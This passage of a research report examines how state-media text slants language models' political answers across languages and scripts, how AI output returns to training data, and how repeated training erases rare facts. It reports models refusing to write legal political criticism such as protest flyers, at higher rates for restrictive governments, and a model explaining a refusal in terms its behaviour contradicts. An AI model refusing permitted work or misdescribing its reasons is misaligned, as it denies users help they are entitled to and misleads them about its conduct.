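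The researchers estimated that the state phrases were less predictable than the ordinary ones, so guessing is a poor explanation for the models' correct completions. The test is therefore good evidence that the commercial models had trained on this wording. It does not show where the models encountered the wording or how much state text they trained on, because the researchers deliberately chose the most distinctive phrases. It also does not show that the text changed the opinions the models express, because a model can reproduce a slogan and still describe the government critically.

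### Adding state news to a model

To test the effect on opinions, Waight and colleagues needed to change a model's training data. They chose Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model that had seen very little Chinese text, and gave copies of it additional pretraining on one of three collections:

- news articles that the Chinese government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled media, similar in subject, year and length
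- ordinary Chinese web pages from CulturaX, without the state-coordinated documents

The researchers trained each copy on up to 64,000 documents, saving versions along the way. They used the same English examples to teach every version to answer questions, then asked each one 144 questions in Chinese about Chinese politics. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from the model without the additional pretraining and chose the answer more favourable to the Chinese government.

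After additional pretraining on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer in nearly 80 percent of comparisons. If the additional pretraining had made no difference, each model would have done so about half the time. The percentage measures how often the retrained model's answer was more favourable, not by how much, so a slight change of tone counts as much as a complete reversal.

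In one example, the original model answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered no and described China as a democratic country. The version trained on other state-controlled news also answered no but described the political system as a hybrid, while the version trained on ordinary web pages still described China as autocratic.

Training on ordinary Chinese web pages also made the answers more favourable overall, though scripted news had the strongest effect. Government scripting therefore cannot explain the whole shift. Some of it may come from Chinese-language writing in general, which includes text by people living under censorship.

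Because the researchers controlled the training data, this is the strongest evidence that state text can cause a slant. They also reproduced the experiment with Llama 3.1. But the state articles came late in the models' training, and later material tends to affect a model more than earlier material. A commercial model is trained on such articles along with trillions of words on other subjects, and then goes through much more elaborate post-training. The experiment shows that the effect is possible, but not how large it is in ChatGPT.

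### The same question in two languages

The retrained Llama models showed the slant most strongly in Chinese. Training on scripted news also affected answers in Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, both of which share some written tokens with Chinese. It had some effect in English too. Waight and colleagues reasoned that if state media had influenced commercial models in the same way, those models should describe the Chinese government more favourably in Chinese than in English.

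The researchers first tested GPT-3.5 with 70 questions about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics. They translated the answers so that each pair was in the same language, then asked nine research assistants which answer was more favourable. On average, 75.3 percent chose the answer originally written in Chinese. For questions that were not about China, the figure was 52.8 percent, close to chance, so GPT-3.5 was not simply more positive about everything in Chinese.

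The researchers used other language models as judges and found the same pattern in more models. The Chinese answer was more favourable in 72.6 percent of comparisons for GPT-3.5, 84.0 percent for GPT-4o, 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet and 88.2 percent for the larger Claude Opus. For several models, the Chinese answers were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea.

The researchers had written these questions themselves, so they repeated the comparison with questions from real users that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. They took 822 from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites. Answers in Chinese were again more favourable. In a sample of Chinese-language political requests from WildChat, half asked ChatGPT to write something, such as a school essay or a work document. This suggests that slanted answers may end up in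 users' own writing, though the researchers did not follow what happened to the text.

The language audits show a real difference between answers but do not establish its cause. People who write in Chinese may hold warmer views of China than people who write in English, even without official influence. A company's post-training may also work differently in the two languages. Pan and Xu's comparison of Chinese and foreign models suggests that direct control of a model matters more than the choice of language. Waight and colleagues found DeepSeek's R1 more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99 percent of their prompts.

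### One language in two scripts

Ahmed and colleagues reduced the problem of comparing different languages by comparing two scripts of written Chinese. People in mainland China mostly write in Simplified characters, while people in Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly use Traditional ones. A question can have the same words and grammar in both scripts, but a model can tell the two versions apart because the characters have different computer codes.

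Between November 2024 and January 2025, the researchers sent requests in both scripts to seven American models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Each request was "Tell me about" followed by a subject. The subjects included 582 keywords that trigger censorship in China, 500 political prisoners, 65 other sensitive subjects and, as a control, 491 random nouns with no political meaning. The researchers made every request ten times.

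In one example, ChatGPT's answer in Simplified Chinese about the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, described their farming, music and festivals and mentioned "some tense relations" with the Han majority. Its answer in Traditional Chinese described surveillance, mass detention and what it called genocide.

The overall results are less consistent than this example. To detect censored language, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish Baidu Baike from Chinese Wikipedia. It correctly sorted 91 percent of a separate set of news articles from Chinese state media and the *New York Times*. For four of the seven models, the classifier labelled significantly more Simplified than Traditional answers as censored. For the two Claude models, it labelled almost none of the Simplified answers as censored, but many of the Traditional ones.

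The researchers also used a sentiment program to measure how opinionated the answers were. Four models were significantly more neutral in Simplified Chinese. The seven models together refused more requests in Traditional characters (9,835) than in Simplified (7,850), which does not fit a simple explanation based on mainland censorship.

Ahmed and colleagues report evidence of bias in every model, but they counted a difference on any one of several measures as evidence. For refusals, they accepted a difference in either direction. They did not adjust for the number of statistical tests, arguing that most of their results were significant. Some differences also appeared with the random nouns, and censorship is unlikely to have caused those. Excluding models whose random nouns showed a significant difference on the same measure leaves three models on the classifier test (GPT-4o and two versions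 of Gemini) and two on the opinion test (GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku).

The researchers acknowledge that cultural differences and the amount of training text in each script could explain some of their findings. Still, the results suggest that a person who has left China may get more mainland-style answers from an American chatbot just because they still write in Simplified characters.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

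Any country with a controlled press and a language of its own might have a similar effect. Waight and colleagues tested this in 37 countries besides China, including Vietnam, each home to at least 70 percent of the world's speakers of its national language. This threshold rules out languages such as Spanish and Arabic, since text in them comes from many countries with different media systems.

The researchers asked GPT and Claude models about each country's government, institutions and leaders, both in English and in the national language. They compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index. Where the press was less free, answers in the national language were more favourable to the government than answers in English. Where the press was freest, the answers differed little, or those in the national language were more critical.

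The relationship also held when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the comparison language, except for Claude Sonnet with Chinese. They did not find the same pattern when they asked about the United States and China instead of the speakers' own country, so the result is not due to a general tendency to be positive in certain languages.

This is only a correlation. Countries with little press freedom differ from freer ones in many other ways, and the researchers did not examine the training data for each language as they had for Chinese. Their explanation is plausible because it fits the China studies, but it would be more convincing if they had also found state-scripted text in, say, Turkmen datasets and shown that adding it to a model's training data produced the same slant.

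Other large institutions may influence models in the same way. From a smaller study of 41 vaccine schedules used in more than 59 countries, Waight and colleagues concluded that influence is not limited to state media and depends partly on whether a language is spoken mainly in one country. They expect the effect to be strongest where an institution publishes a lot of consistently worded text in a language with little other training data. Accurate advice from a health ministry could meet those conditions as easily as propaganda could.

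### Newer models and the missing evidence for a loop

The models in the Nature paper were old by the time it appeared in May 2026, so the researchers repeated the main tests on newer ones. The audit on Waight and colleagues' companion website covers 38 countries. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourable the answers in its national language tended to be, relative to those in English. The correlation was −0.89, where −1 would put the countries exactly on a falling straight line and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Differences in press freedom therefore account statistically for about 79 percent of the variation between countries (0.89 squared), but the correlation does not show that one causes the other.

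All the newer models also gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. They completed the state-media phrases much more often than the older models did. Model improvements had therefore not removed the slant by mid-2026.

The newer models completed more state media phrases than the older ones, but they also completed more ordinary web phrases, so the increase was not specific to state media. Larger models usually memorise more of their training data, which alone could explain the increase. The researchers did not trace any of the change to AI-written text, so the increase does not show that censored AI output entered the training data and reinforced the slant from one generation of models to the next.

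The matching documents in CulturaX are even less likely to come from a loop. The dataset's newest parts date from around the time of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, before chatbots had filled much of the web, so people wrote nearly all the state text the researchers found there. The studies therefore concern the influence of human-written state media on models. That influence could continue for decades even if no model learned from another model's answers.

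Researchers could test for a feedback loop by removing AI-written text from the training data and checking whether the slant fades, but they would first need to identify which documents AI wrote.

In Good Authority, the researchers write that they have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence language models, though they expect some to try. A government could do this without access to an AI company by publishing more free text in its own language and waiting for crawlers to collect it.

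### Refusing to criticise foreign governments

State media can make a model's answers more favourable to the government behind that media, but a model may also refuse to write political criticism. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) covers such refusals in English, about governments around the world. The Board, an independent body that Meta funds through a trust, reviews Meta's decisions about content on its platforms.

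In March 2026, its researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The requests were about leaders and institutions in five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The researchers sent the requests from Australia, where the criticism would be legal, and turned off the hosting companies' additional content filters.

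The models refused 34 percent of requests for a protest flyer or a satirical limerick about the restrictive places and 14 percent of those about the permissive ones. Individual models behaved very differently, as results for eight of them show.

| Model | Refusals about permissive places | Refusals about restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
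| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro come from the same company, but only one of them treated the two groups differently. This suggests that training on the web does not inevitably lead a model to refuse.

The difference between the two groups did not extend to other requests. For both groups, the models refused 41 percent of requests for a yes-or-no opinion about a government and more than 90 percent of requests for material justifying or satirising violence.

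Some refusals cited the law. Gemini 3 Pro's refusal to write a flyer against the king of Thailand, for example, cited the country's ban on insulting the monarchy. But a model's explanation of its own behaviour is not reliable. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, and some of those refusals stated that it did not produce such material about any political leader. It nevertheless wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump.

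Local law also doesn't fully explain the results for Taiwan. Taiwan protects political speech, but Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5 percent of requests about it, compared with 7.5 percent for the other permissive places. The model may have learned to treat Taiwan as sensitive because of its dispute with China, or its developers may have trained it to be cautious about territorial conflicts.

Concern for users' safety may be another cause. The reasoning mentioned risk in 57 percent of the 232 answers that advised against protest in the restrictive places, compared with 12 percent of the 145 that did so for the permissive places. Warning that protesters could go to prison is different from supporting the government that would imprison them, and the models that gave opinions were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments than the restrictive ones.

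The Oversight Board could not separate the effects of training data, post-training and deliberate company policy, and says several may be involved at once. It suggests that weak associations learned from training data could explain some of the differences, while post-training is more likely to cause the more consistent behaviour. The study covered only ten places and used a small set of requests, so it provides little evidence about other countries. It found that some models are less likely to help people criticise repressive governments, even where criticism is legal, but did not establish that those governments caused the refusals.

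## How model outputs return to training data

People wrote almost all of the state text that Waight and colleagues found in CulturaX. For a feedback loop to form, censored models' answers would also have to reach later models. This could happen in four ways: crawlers collect AI-written pages, developers generate training text with a model, developers build a new model from an existing one, or chatbots look up AI-written pages while answering.

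### AI-written pages in web crawls

After a person posts a chatbot's answer online, a crawler finds the page by following links and collects it without anyone choosing it. A developer later runs the same filters over billions of pages, typically removing spam, very short pages, near-identical copies and text that a classifier rates as poorly written. Chinese developers must also filter for political risks, but a censored answer would easily pass that check. Removing copies would reduce a thousand identical refusals to one, but it would leave a thousand differently worded versions of the official account.

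An answer posted online can end up in the training data of several companies' models. Vu and colleagues compared the training sources that developers had published and found substantial overlap. GPT-3, the first Llama and Phi-2, from three different companies, all used text from Common Crawl. When developers trained a new version, they tended to keep some of the old data and add newly collected pages, so older human writing remained in the training data. Most of this evidence is from before 2024, because companies have since stopped publishing such details.

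### How much of the web AI has written

For *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that about 24 percent of pages in the last snapshot contained text that AI had generated or edited. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

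Programs that detect AI text sometimes miss it and sometimes flag human writing, so the share of pages they flag is not the share that AI wrote. If *p* is the true share, then:

flagged share = *p* × (share of AI pages caught) + (1 − *p*) × (share of human pages wrongly flagged)

Suppose a detector catches 72.5 percent of AI pages and wrongly flags 4.5 percent of human ones, roughly the rates for the study's main detector on English text. If it flags 20 percent of a sample, the true share of AI pages is (20 − 4.5) / (72.5 − 4.5), or about 23 percent. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction that allowed error rates to differ by kind of page. They estimated the rate of wrong flags by running the detectors on pages crawled before 2022, when AI had written almost none of the web, and the rate of misses by using test collections of known AI text.

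| Kind of page, August 2026 | Estimated share with AI-generated or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| On .com sites | 29.5% |
| On .edu sites | 6.1% |
| On .gov sites | 5.8% |
| On the sites most central to the web's network of links | 11.6% |
| On the least central sites | 27.5% |

The figure for non-English pages is much less certain than the figure for English pages. The detector caught only 36 percent of the AI texts in a multilingual test collection, so the estimate counts each flagged page as almost three AI pages. But the test texts came from 2023 models. If the detector catches 60 percent of newer AI text, the same number of flags would imply a share closer to 10 percent than the estimated 17.

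The test collection included Chinese, but the researchers give no separate estimate for Chinese pages. Their crawls also leave out text inside apps and behind logins, where a lot of Chinese writing appears. The share of the Chinese web written by AI therefore remains unknown.

A Pew Research Center study, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), found a much lower share for English, with significant signs of AI authorship on 10 percent of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026. Both teams used pages from Common Crawl and the open version of the Pangram detector. But Bestvater and colleagues did not adjust their figure for AI-written pages the detector missed, and the two teams may also have distinguished light from substantial editing differently. That distinction matters for the feedback loop because a chatbot that only corrects someone's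 grammar adds little or no political slant.

Recent pages contain far more AI text than the web as a whole. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI on more than a third of pages dated after ChatGPT's release. However, only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a publication date in their code, according to the Pew Research Center's account of its methods, and those pages may not be typical.

*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) examined new websites using pages saved by the Internet Archive. AI had written all or part of about 35 percent of new English-language sites by mid-2025, as The Decoder reports. A developer who keeps an old corpus and adds only new pages will therefore add a higher proportion of AI text than the 24 percent figure suggests.

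### Datasets that developers generate with a model

When developers generate training text on purpose, they choose the teacher model and usually the questions. Several public datasets contain the output of Chinese models. OpenThoughts-114k and OpenR1-Math-220k consist of problems with worked reasoning from DeepSeek's R1, and Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron post-training dataset includes output from R1 and Qwen. These datasets mostly cover mathematics, programming and science. Developers can check many of the answers automatically, and few of the questions touch on politics.

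The Magpie datasets are more vulnerable to political gaps. To make one of them, researchers gave a Qwen2 chat model only the marker that opens a user's turn. The model then wrote a question and answered it, so the teacher model determined the subjects as well as the answers. If a teacher rarely produces questions about dissidents, the student will be trained on few examples about them, and there will be no refusals to reveal the gap.

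Developers often discard refusals from generated data because they want a helpful student model. This filtering removes the most obvious censored output but keeps fluent answers that omit facts or give the official account.

American companies also generate private training data with Chinese models. In *综述｜中国开放权重模型加速融入全球AI产业链*, a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Wu (2026) describes how Thinking Machines Lab used open-weight models to write examples for the first stage of post-training its Inkling model. One of the models was Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Xinhua has an interest in promoting Chinese technology, but Wu cites Thinking Machines' own technical description. Wu does not say whether any of the examples concerned politics.

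### New models built from open-weight ones

A company that builds on an open-weight model inherits its parameters, along with whatever the model has learned to say or leave out. The company can't filter the text that shaped those parameters, because that training is already over. It can only choose which model to start from and how to train it further.

Wu's examples include Harvey, an American legal AI company that built its Tenet model on Moonshot's Kimi K3, and the maker of the code editor Cursor, which built two programming models on Kimi K2.5. Harvey spent about two months training Tenet in about 1,750 simulated legal settings. Developers training a model to draft better contracts have little reason to check what it says about Chinese political prisoners, so they could miss an inherited gap. Experiments are needed to measure how much of a base model's censorship survives such training.

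*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) measured how often people build on Chinese models, tracking about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. In November 2023, Chinese models were the base of 10 percent of new derivatives (fine-tuned versions and other adaptations). By February 2026 the figure was 70 percent, and Qwen alone accounted for 69 percent. The counts rely on tags in which people name the base model they used. They exclude derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies that people had only converted to run on their own computers.

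Estimates of the number of Qwen derivatives differ by a factor of two. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 in a statement to Fortune (2026). Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face report that counted 151,448, with 180 to 210 new ones appearing each day in the first seven months of 2026.

Hugging Face counts 134,553 derivatives of Qwen models, of which 94,320 are adapters. These are small add-ons that change a model's behaviour without changing its original parameters. Another 28,908 are fine-tuned models, compared with 32,433 for Google. The Qwen total includes some image generators, which don't answer questions on subjects such as history.

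Each derivative counts once in these totals, whether it has one user or a million. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), 85.6 percent of the models on the site have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. A derivative's output reaches the web only when people publish it, so a few popular products built on Kimi could add more text than thousands of hobbyists' adapters.

### Pages that chatbots look up

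Many chatbots search the web before they answer. A search engine ranks the pages, the model uses some of them, and the chatbot's company may block certain sites. The retrieved pages do not change the model's parameters, so correcting or deleting a bad page can fix the next answer. But if a user posts the answer online, a crawler can collect it, and the post may not show readers which page the answer came from.

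Some of the pages available to chatbots come from AI-written reference works. In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that its Grok model writes. Other companies' chatbots could reproduce its mistakes and omissions in their answers without being trained on it.

AI-written sites may also be more common in search results than on the web as a whole. For *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025), researchers searched Bing for 2,000 article titles from the how-to site wikiHow. Of the 10,232 sites with enough pages to assess, about 10 percent consisted mainly of AI text, compared with 4.3 percent of 10,479 random sites from Common Crawl. The random sites went back to 2020, before ChatGPT, so their age may explain part of the difference. The searches were also about practical tasks, and results for political subjects could be quite different.

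### Text crossing between the United States and China

Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that American companies accuse Chinese rivals of distilling their models, while prominent American developers build products on Chinese ones. Outputs from one country's models can also end up in the other's training data unintentionally. In its account of R1's training, DeepSeek acknowledged that some of the web pages it had used contained many answers from OpenAI's models, but said it had not included such text deliberately.

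Training on the outputs of American models could weaken Chinese censorship by supplying facts that Chinese web pages lack. A Chinese developer would still have to pass the registration tests, and might train the new model to withhold those facts. Someone who downloaded the model could then undo that suppression more easily than they could add missing facts.

The content of a model's answers depends largely on what the developer asks. A million answers about programming contain almost no political history. But a developer could also ask an American model to write polite evasions of political questions and use them in post-training. American models also tend to describe the Chinese government more favourably in Chinese than in English, so official wording could pass from a Chinese newspaper into an American model, and then into a Chinese model trained on its answers.

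In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) use a graph with an arrow from each model to every model that trains on its output. Some arrows will be missing because language, regional restrictions and licences limit which outputs developers can use. For a broad class of statistical models, Wu, Zhou and Su prove that errors stay under control if every model receives information from a reliable source, directly or through other models.

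In their mathematics, natural data is reliable because it comes straight from the population the models are meant to learn. Chinese web pages from before ChatGPT are natural in the sense that people wrote them, but censors had already removed part of the record. Adding more of these pages could keep a model's writing varied without restoring what the censors deleted.

### Why the total volume misleads

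For any one event, the censored share of the text about it matters more than whether AI has written 10 or 24 percent of the web. If a corpus's only documents about the event are *h* human documents and *c* censored AI documents, the censored share is *c* / (*h* + *c*).

Imagine that 300 censored AI documents about an event enter a corpus of a billion documents. They make up 0.00003 percent of the whole corpus, but their share of the topic could be small or very large:

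| Human documents on the topic | Censored AI documents | Censored share of the topic |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 300 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 23% |
| 50 | 300 | 86% |

The example assumes that an obscure event attracts as many AI documents as a famous one. If people asked chatbots about events in proportion to what humans had already written, the event with 50 human documents would get one or two AI documents, and the AI share would again be about 3 percent. The share rises for obscure events when someone generates text regardless of public interest, such as a history page for every county in China or a biography for every name on a list. The growth of AI text on little-linked sites is consistent with such bulk publishing, though Visokay and colleagues did not examine what the pages were about.

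If uncensored models added 600 accurate documents about the event that has only 50 human-written ones, the censored share would fall from 86 to 32 percent. But many of those models may know nothing about the event, because they would have had only those 50 documents to learn from.

The 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, the standard example in tests of Chinese chatbots, is one of the events least likely to become a blind spot, because people outside China have written so much about it. A land protest in a single county is at much greater risk if a few local reporters covered it and censors then deleted most of their articles. A later model could answer questions about Tiananmen accurately and still repeat the official account of the county protest.

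### What nobody has measured

Nobody appears to have measured how much censored AI output any training corpus contains. Waight and colleagues counted state-coordinated text, nearly all of it written by people. Visokay and colleagues estimated the amount of AI-written text on all subjects. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) classified the political leanings of open training datasets. They found more left-leaning than right-leaning material, and the stances in the data correlated strongly with those of the models. Their work shows that researchers can audit open corpora for political content, but they did not look for the output of censored models.

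To measure what share of the documents about a sensitive event come from censored models, researchers would need a corpus that records each document's date and web address, a large collection of answers from censored models, and a list of sensitive events, from famous to very obscure, with the main facts about each. They could then search successive web crawls for passages that match the models' answers, and count the human-written documents on each event to calculate the share.

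Crawls from before 2022 would serve as a check, since a person almost certainly wrote any matching text in them. The check matters because Chinese chatbots and state newspapers share many phrases. Researchers would have to discard those phrases and rely on wording characteristic of the models. They would also need a detector that works on recent Chinese AI text to find answers that people had reworded before posting.

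Searching for refusals would be easier but would miss most of the problem, because R1 seldom refused outright when Qiu and colleagues asked it about censored topics.

Common Crawl is public, so independent researchers could run this search without any company's help. They could not search private synthetic datasets or find out how much weight a company gives each source in training. For that, developers would have to open their corpora to auditors or run the search themselves and publish the results.

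## What repeated training on model output does to rare information

Repeated training on model output can cause model collapse, the loss of rare content and variety, even when nothing is censored. A politically sensitive fact may therefore disappear because it was rare rather than because it was sensitive, so it helps to know first what happens without censorship.

### The experiment in *Nature*

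In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) further trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a set of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. The continuations formed a new dataset of the same size, which they used to train the next model. They repeated the process for nine generations, starting each time from a pretrained model.

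The researchers measured the damage with perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. A perplexity of 34 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. The model trained on the real articles scored 34 on test articles. Models trained only on generated text scored 20 to 28 points worse. When the researchers mixed in a random 10 percent of the original data at every generation, performance declined only slightly.

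In one example, the first model continued a prompt about medieval church towers with somewhat confused remarks on architecture, while the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Over the generations, the models produced more and more text that the first model would have rated as very likely, along with some sequences it would never have written. Collapse therefore adds errors as well as removing rare content.

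Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, in which rare content starts to disappear, from late collapse, in which the output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data. Early collapse matters more for blind spots because the model still writes fluently, which makes the loss harder to notice.

They trace the process to three sources of error:

- Statistical approximation error comes from training on a limited sample, which may contain no examples of something rare.
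- Functional expressivity error occurs when a model is too simple to represent the data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks.
- Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure, which may miss the best solution even with unlimited data.

Two details of the experiment make its results hard to apply elsewhere. The researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so tends to leave out unusual ones. But they also took prompts from the original articles at every generation, so some human text kept influencing the output.

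### How sampling loses a rare account

Shumailov and colleagues consider sampling the main source of error, and its effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that one of the 1,000 documents in a corpus gives an accurate account of a local protest, so the account has a frequency of 0.001. A model learns this frequency exactly and writes 1,000 new documents, each independent of the others. The developer then deletes the old corpus and trains the next model on the new one. The chance that none of the new documents contains the account is:

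0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

If a model's output omits an account, the next model trained only on that output has no examples of the account and cannot produce it. Later models cannot recover it without outside data.

In the other 63 percent of cases, the account appears at least once. Averaged over all cases, the number of copies stays at one. But each new generation could lose the account, and the loss is permanent. The number of copies stops changing only when the account is in none of the 1,000 documents or in all of them. Because the average stays at one copy, the account ends up in all of them in 0.1 percent of runs and disappears in the other 99.9 percent.

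The average therefore gives little idea of what happens in a single run. If 1,000 developers ran this process separately, about 999 would eventually lose the account, and about one would end up with only that account.

In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) calculated how long such a loss takes. For an account that makes up a small part of the corpus, the chance of survival depends on the number of copies at the start:

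chance of survival after *k* generations ≈ 1 − e^(−*c* × *g*ₖ)

Here *c* is the number of copies in the original corpus. The value of *g* is 1 for the first generation, and each later value is 1 − e^(−previous value). This gives the following chances:

| Copies in the original corpus | After 1 generation | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 82% | 18% |
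| 100 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 86% |

In this calculation, an account with ten copies is about as likely to survive in a corpus of a million documents as in one of a billion, as long as each new corpus is as large as the last. A famous event with thousands of accounts would last for a very long time, while an event that only two local reporters covered could disappear within a few generations.

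The calculation assumes that the developer discards all old data, adds nothing from outside and keeps the corpus the same size. It also assumes that the model reproduces every frequency exactly. Real models can write sentences absent from their training data, so a model might invent a plausible protest in the right county. It could not work out the actual date or the names of the dead. Developers also often generate text with settings that favour likely words, which would remove rare accounts faster than the table shows.

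### Measuring the loss in text

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, tested the sampling explanation on two books, Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and Melville's *Moby-Dick*. The main experiment used a very simple model that predicts each word from the two before it. Each generation trained on 30,000 tokens, and Le counted how many rare words, meaning those outside the 1,000 most common, were still in the training text after 12 generations. The results for Darwin, as a share of the rare words in the first generation's text, were:

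| What each generation trained on | Rare words remaining |
|---|---|
| Model output only | 20% |
| 10% newly drawn human text | 49% |
| 30% newly drawn human text | 75% |
| 50% newly drawn human text | 86% |
| All text from every earlier generation | 100% |

Le predicted these losses, except those in the last row, from word frequencies alone, using the same kind of calculation as in the protest example. The predictions were within three percentage points of the actual losses at every generation for both books, so sampling accounts for nearly all of the loss in this simple model.

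A small amount of human text preserved more rare words than its share suggests. In the 10 percent condition, each generation's human text contained only 15 percent of the rare words, but the models also passed on some from earlier generations, so about half remained.

A pretrained model lost fewer rare words than the calculation predicted. Le repeated the test with OPT-125m, restarting from the same pretrained model at each generation and letting it write without human prompts. After ten generations of training on its own output, 59 percent of the rare words remained, compared with a predicted 33 percent. Le thinks more survived because the pretrained model had already learned many of them and kept reintroducing them. Similarly, a model that learned about 1989 in pretraining would start with information that a new model trained only on generated text would lack.

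Larger models also lose rare material first. For *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B on their own output for ten generations, using 50,000 passages per generation. Rare linguistic forms disappeared before common ones, a pattern similar to what researchers have observed when people learn and pass on language. This is only indirect evidence about historical facts because the study measured features such as verb forms and sentence constructions.

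### Replacing old data or keeping it

All these losses depend on whether the developer discards the old data after each generation (replacement) or keeps it and adds the new text (accumulation).

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacement with accumulation, using small language models trained from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Under replacement, each generation was worse at predicting the original kind of story, while under accumulation, later models did as well as the first or better. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the "real" data was also model output, though it came from outside the loop.

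Accumulation also gives later models more data, which could have explained the result. The researchers tested this by replacing the data each time with a larger set of new model text. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so keeping the original data also helps.

They found the same contrast in the mathematics of linear regression. If the first generation's error is 1, the error after *k* generations is *k* under replacement. Under accumulation it is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*k*², which never exceeds 1.65.

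Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, studied a bell curve, whose variance measures how widely its values spread. Each generation estimates the curve from the available data and draws *n* new values from it. Under replacement, the variance eventually falls to zero and every new value is the same. Under accumulation, the expected variance settles at this fraction of the original:

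sin(π/√*n*) / (π/√*n*)

This is about 84 percent for *n* = 10 and 98 percent for *n* = 100. The formula is the product of 1 − 1/*n*, 1 − 1/(4*n*), 1 − 1/(9*n*) and so on, with one factor for each generation. With *n* = 10, the expected variance falls by 10 percent in the first generation, 2.5 percent in the second and 0.1 percent in the tenth. The losses shrink because each new batch is a smaller part of the growing pool.

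Models can lose some details even when the average stays stable. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on photographs of faces. Accumulation preserved broad differences, such as those between men and women, but the later models no longer seemed to generate glasses and accessories, even though the photographs with glasses were still in the training data.

The protest account could also become scarce under accumulation. The original document stays in the pool, but if the next nine batches of 1,000 documents all omit the account, it falls from one document in 1,000 to one in 10,000. The chance of this is about 6 percent. A model trained on the whole pool might then rarely mention the protest, although the information would still be there for anyone who searched the corpus or gave the document more weight.

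Training on a pool that keeps growing may take more compute than developers have. Kazdan and colleagues therefore tested a compromise in which all the data accumulates but each model trains on a random sample of fixed size. These models had higher error than models trained on the whole pool, but the error usually levelled off. In the protest example, a sample of 1,000 from the pool of 10,000 would miss the account about 90 percent of the time. The loss would not be permanent, as it would be under replacement, because the account would stay in the pool and the next sample could include it.

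### The dispute over real developers

Researchers disagree about whether model collapse threatens real AI systems, partly because they use the term for different things. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some refer to average error on real data, others to the loss of rare data, and others to the appearance of invented data.

Two teams could therefore disagree about whether the same result counted as collapse. In one experiment, the error of an image generator doubled by the fifth generation and then stopped rising. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because its definition included any increase in error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues disagreed because their definition required the error to keep growing.

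In a position paper, Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming predictions depend on replacement, which is not how developers build large models. Existing web data remains available after a model is trained, pretraining datasets have been growing, and developers filter them for quality. The published training sources that Vu and colleagues compared support this. But several people who wrote the position paper also worked on the studies of accumulation, so it is not an independent assessment of that research.

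Filtering could also add outside information. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* reports that retraining on generated data need not cause collapse if a person or a better model checks the data. But the checker must have information that the model lacks, and few checkers would have any about an obscure protest.

Accumulation describes pretraining better than post-training. In post-training, a developer may generate an entirely new set of example answers for each model, which is closer to replacement. The model still keeps much of what it learned in pretraining, though.

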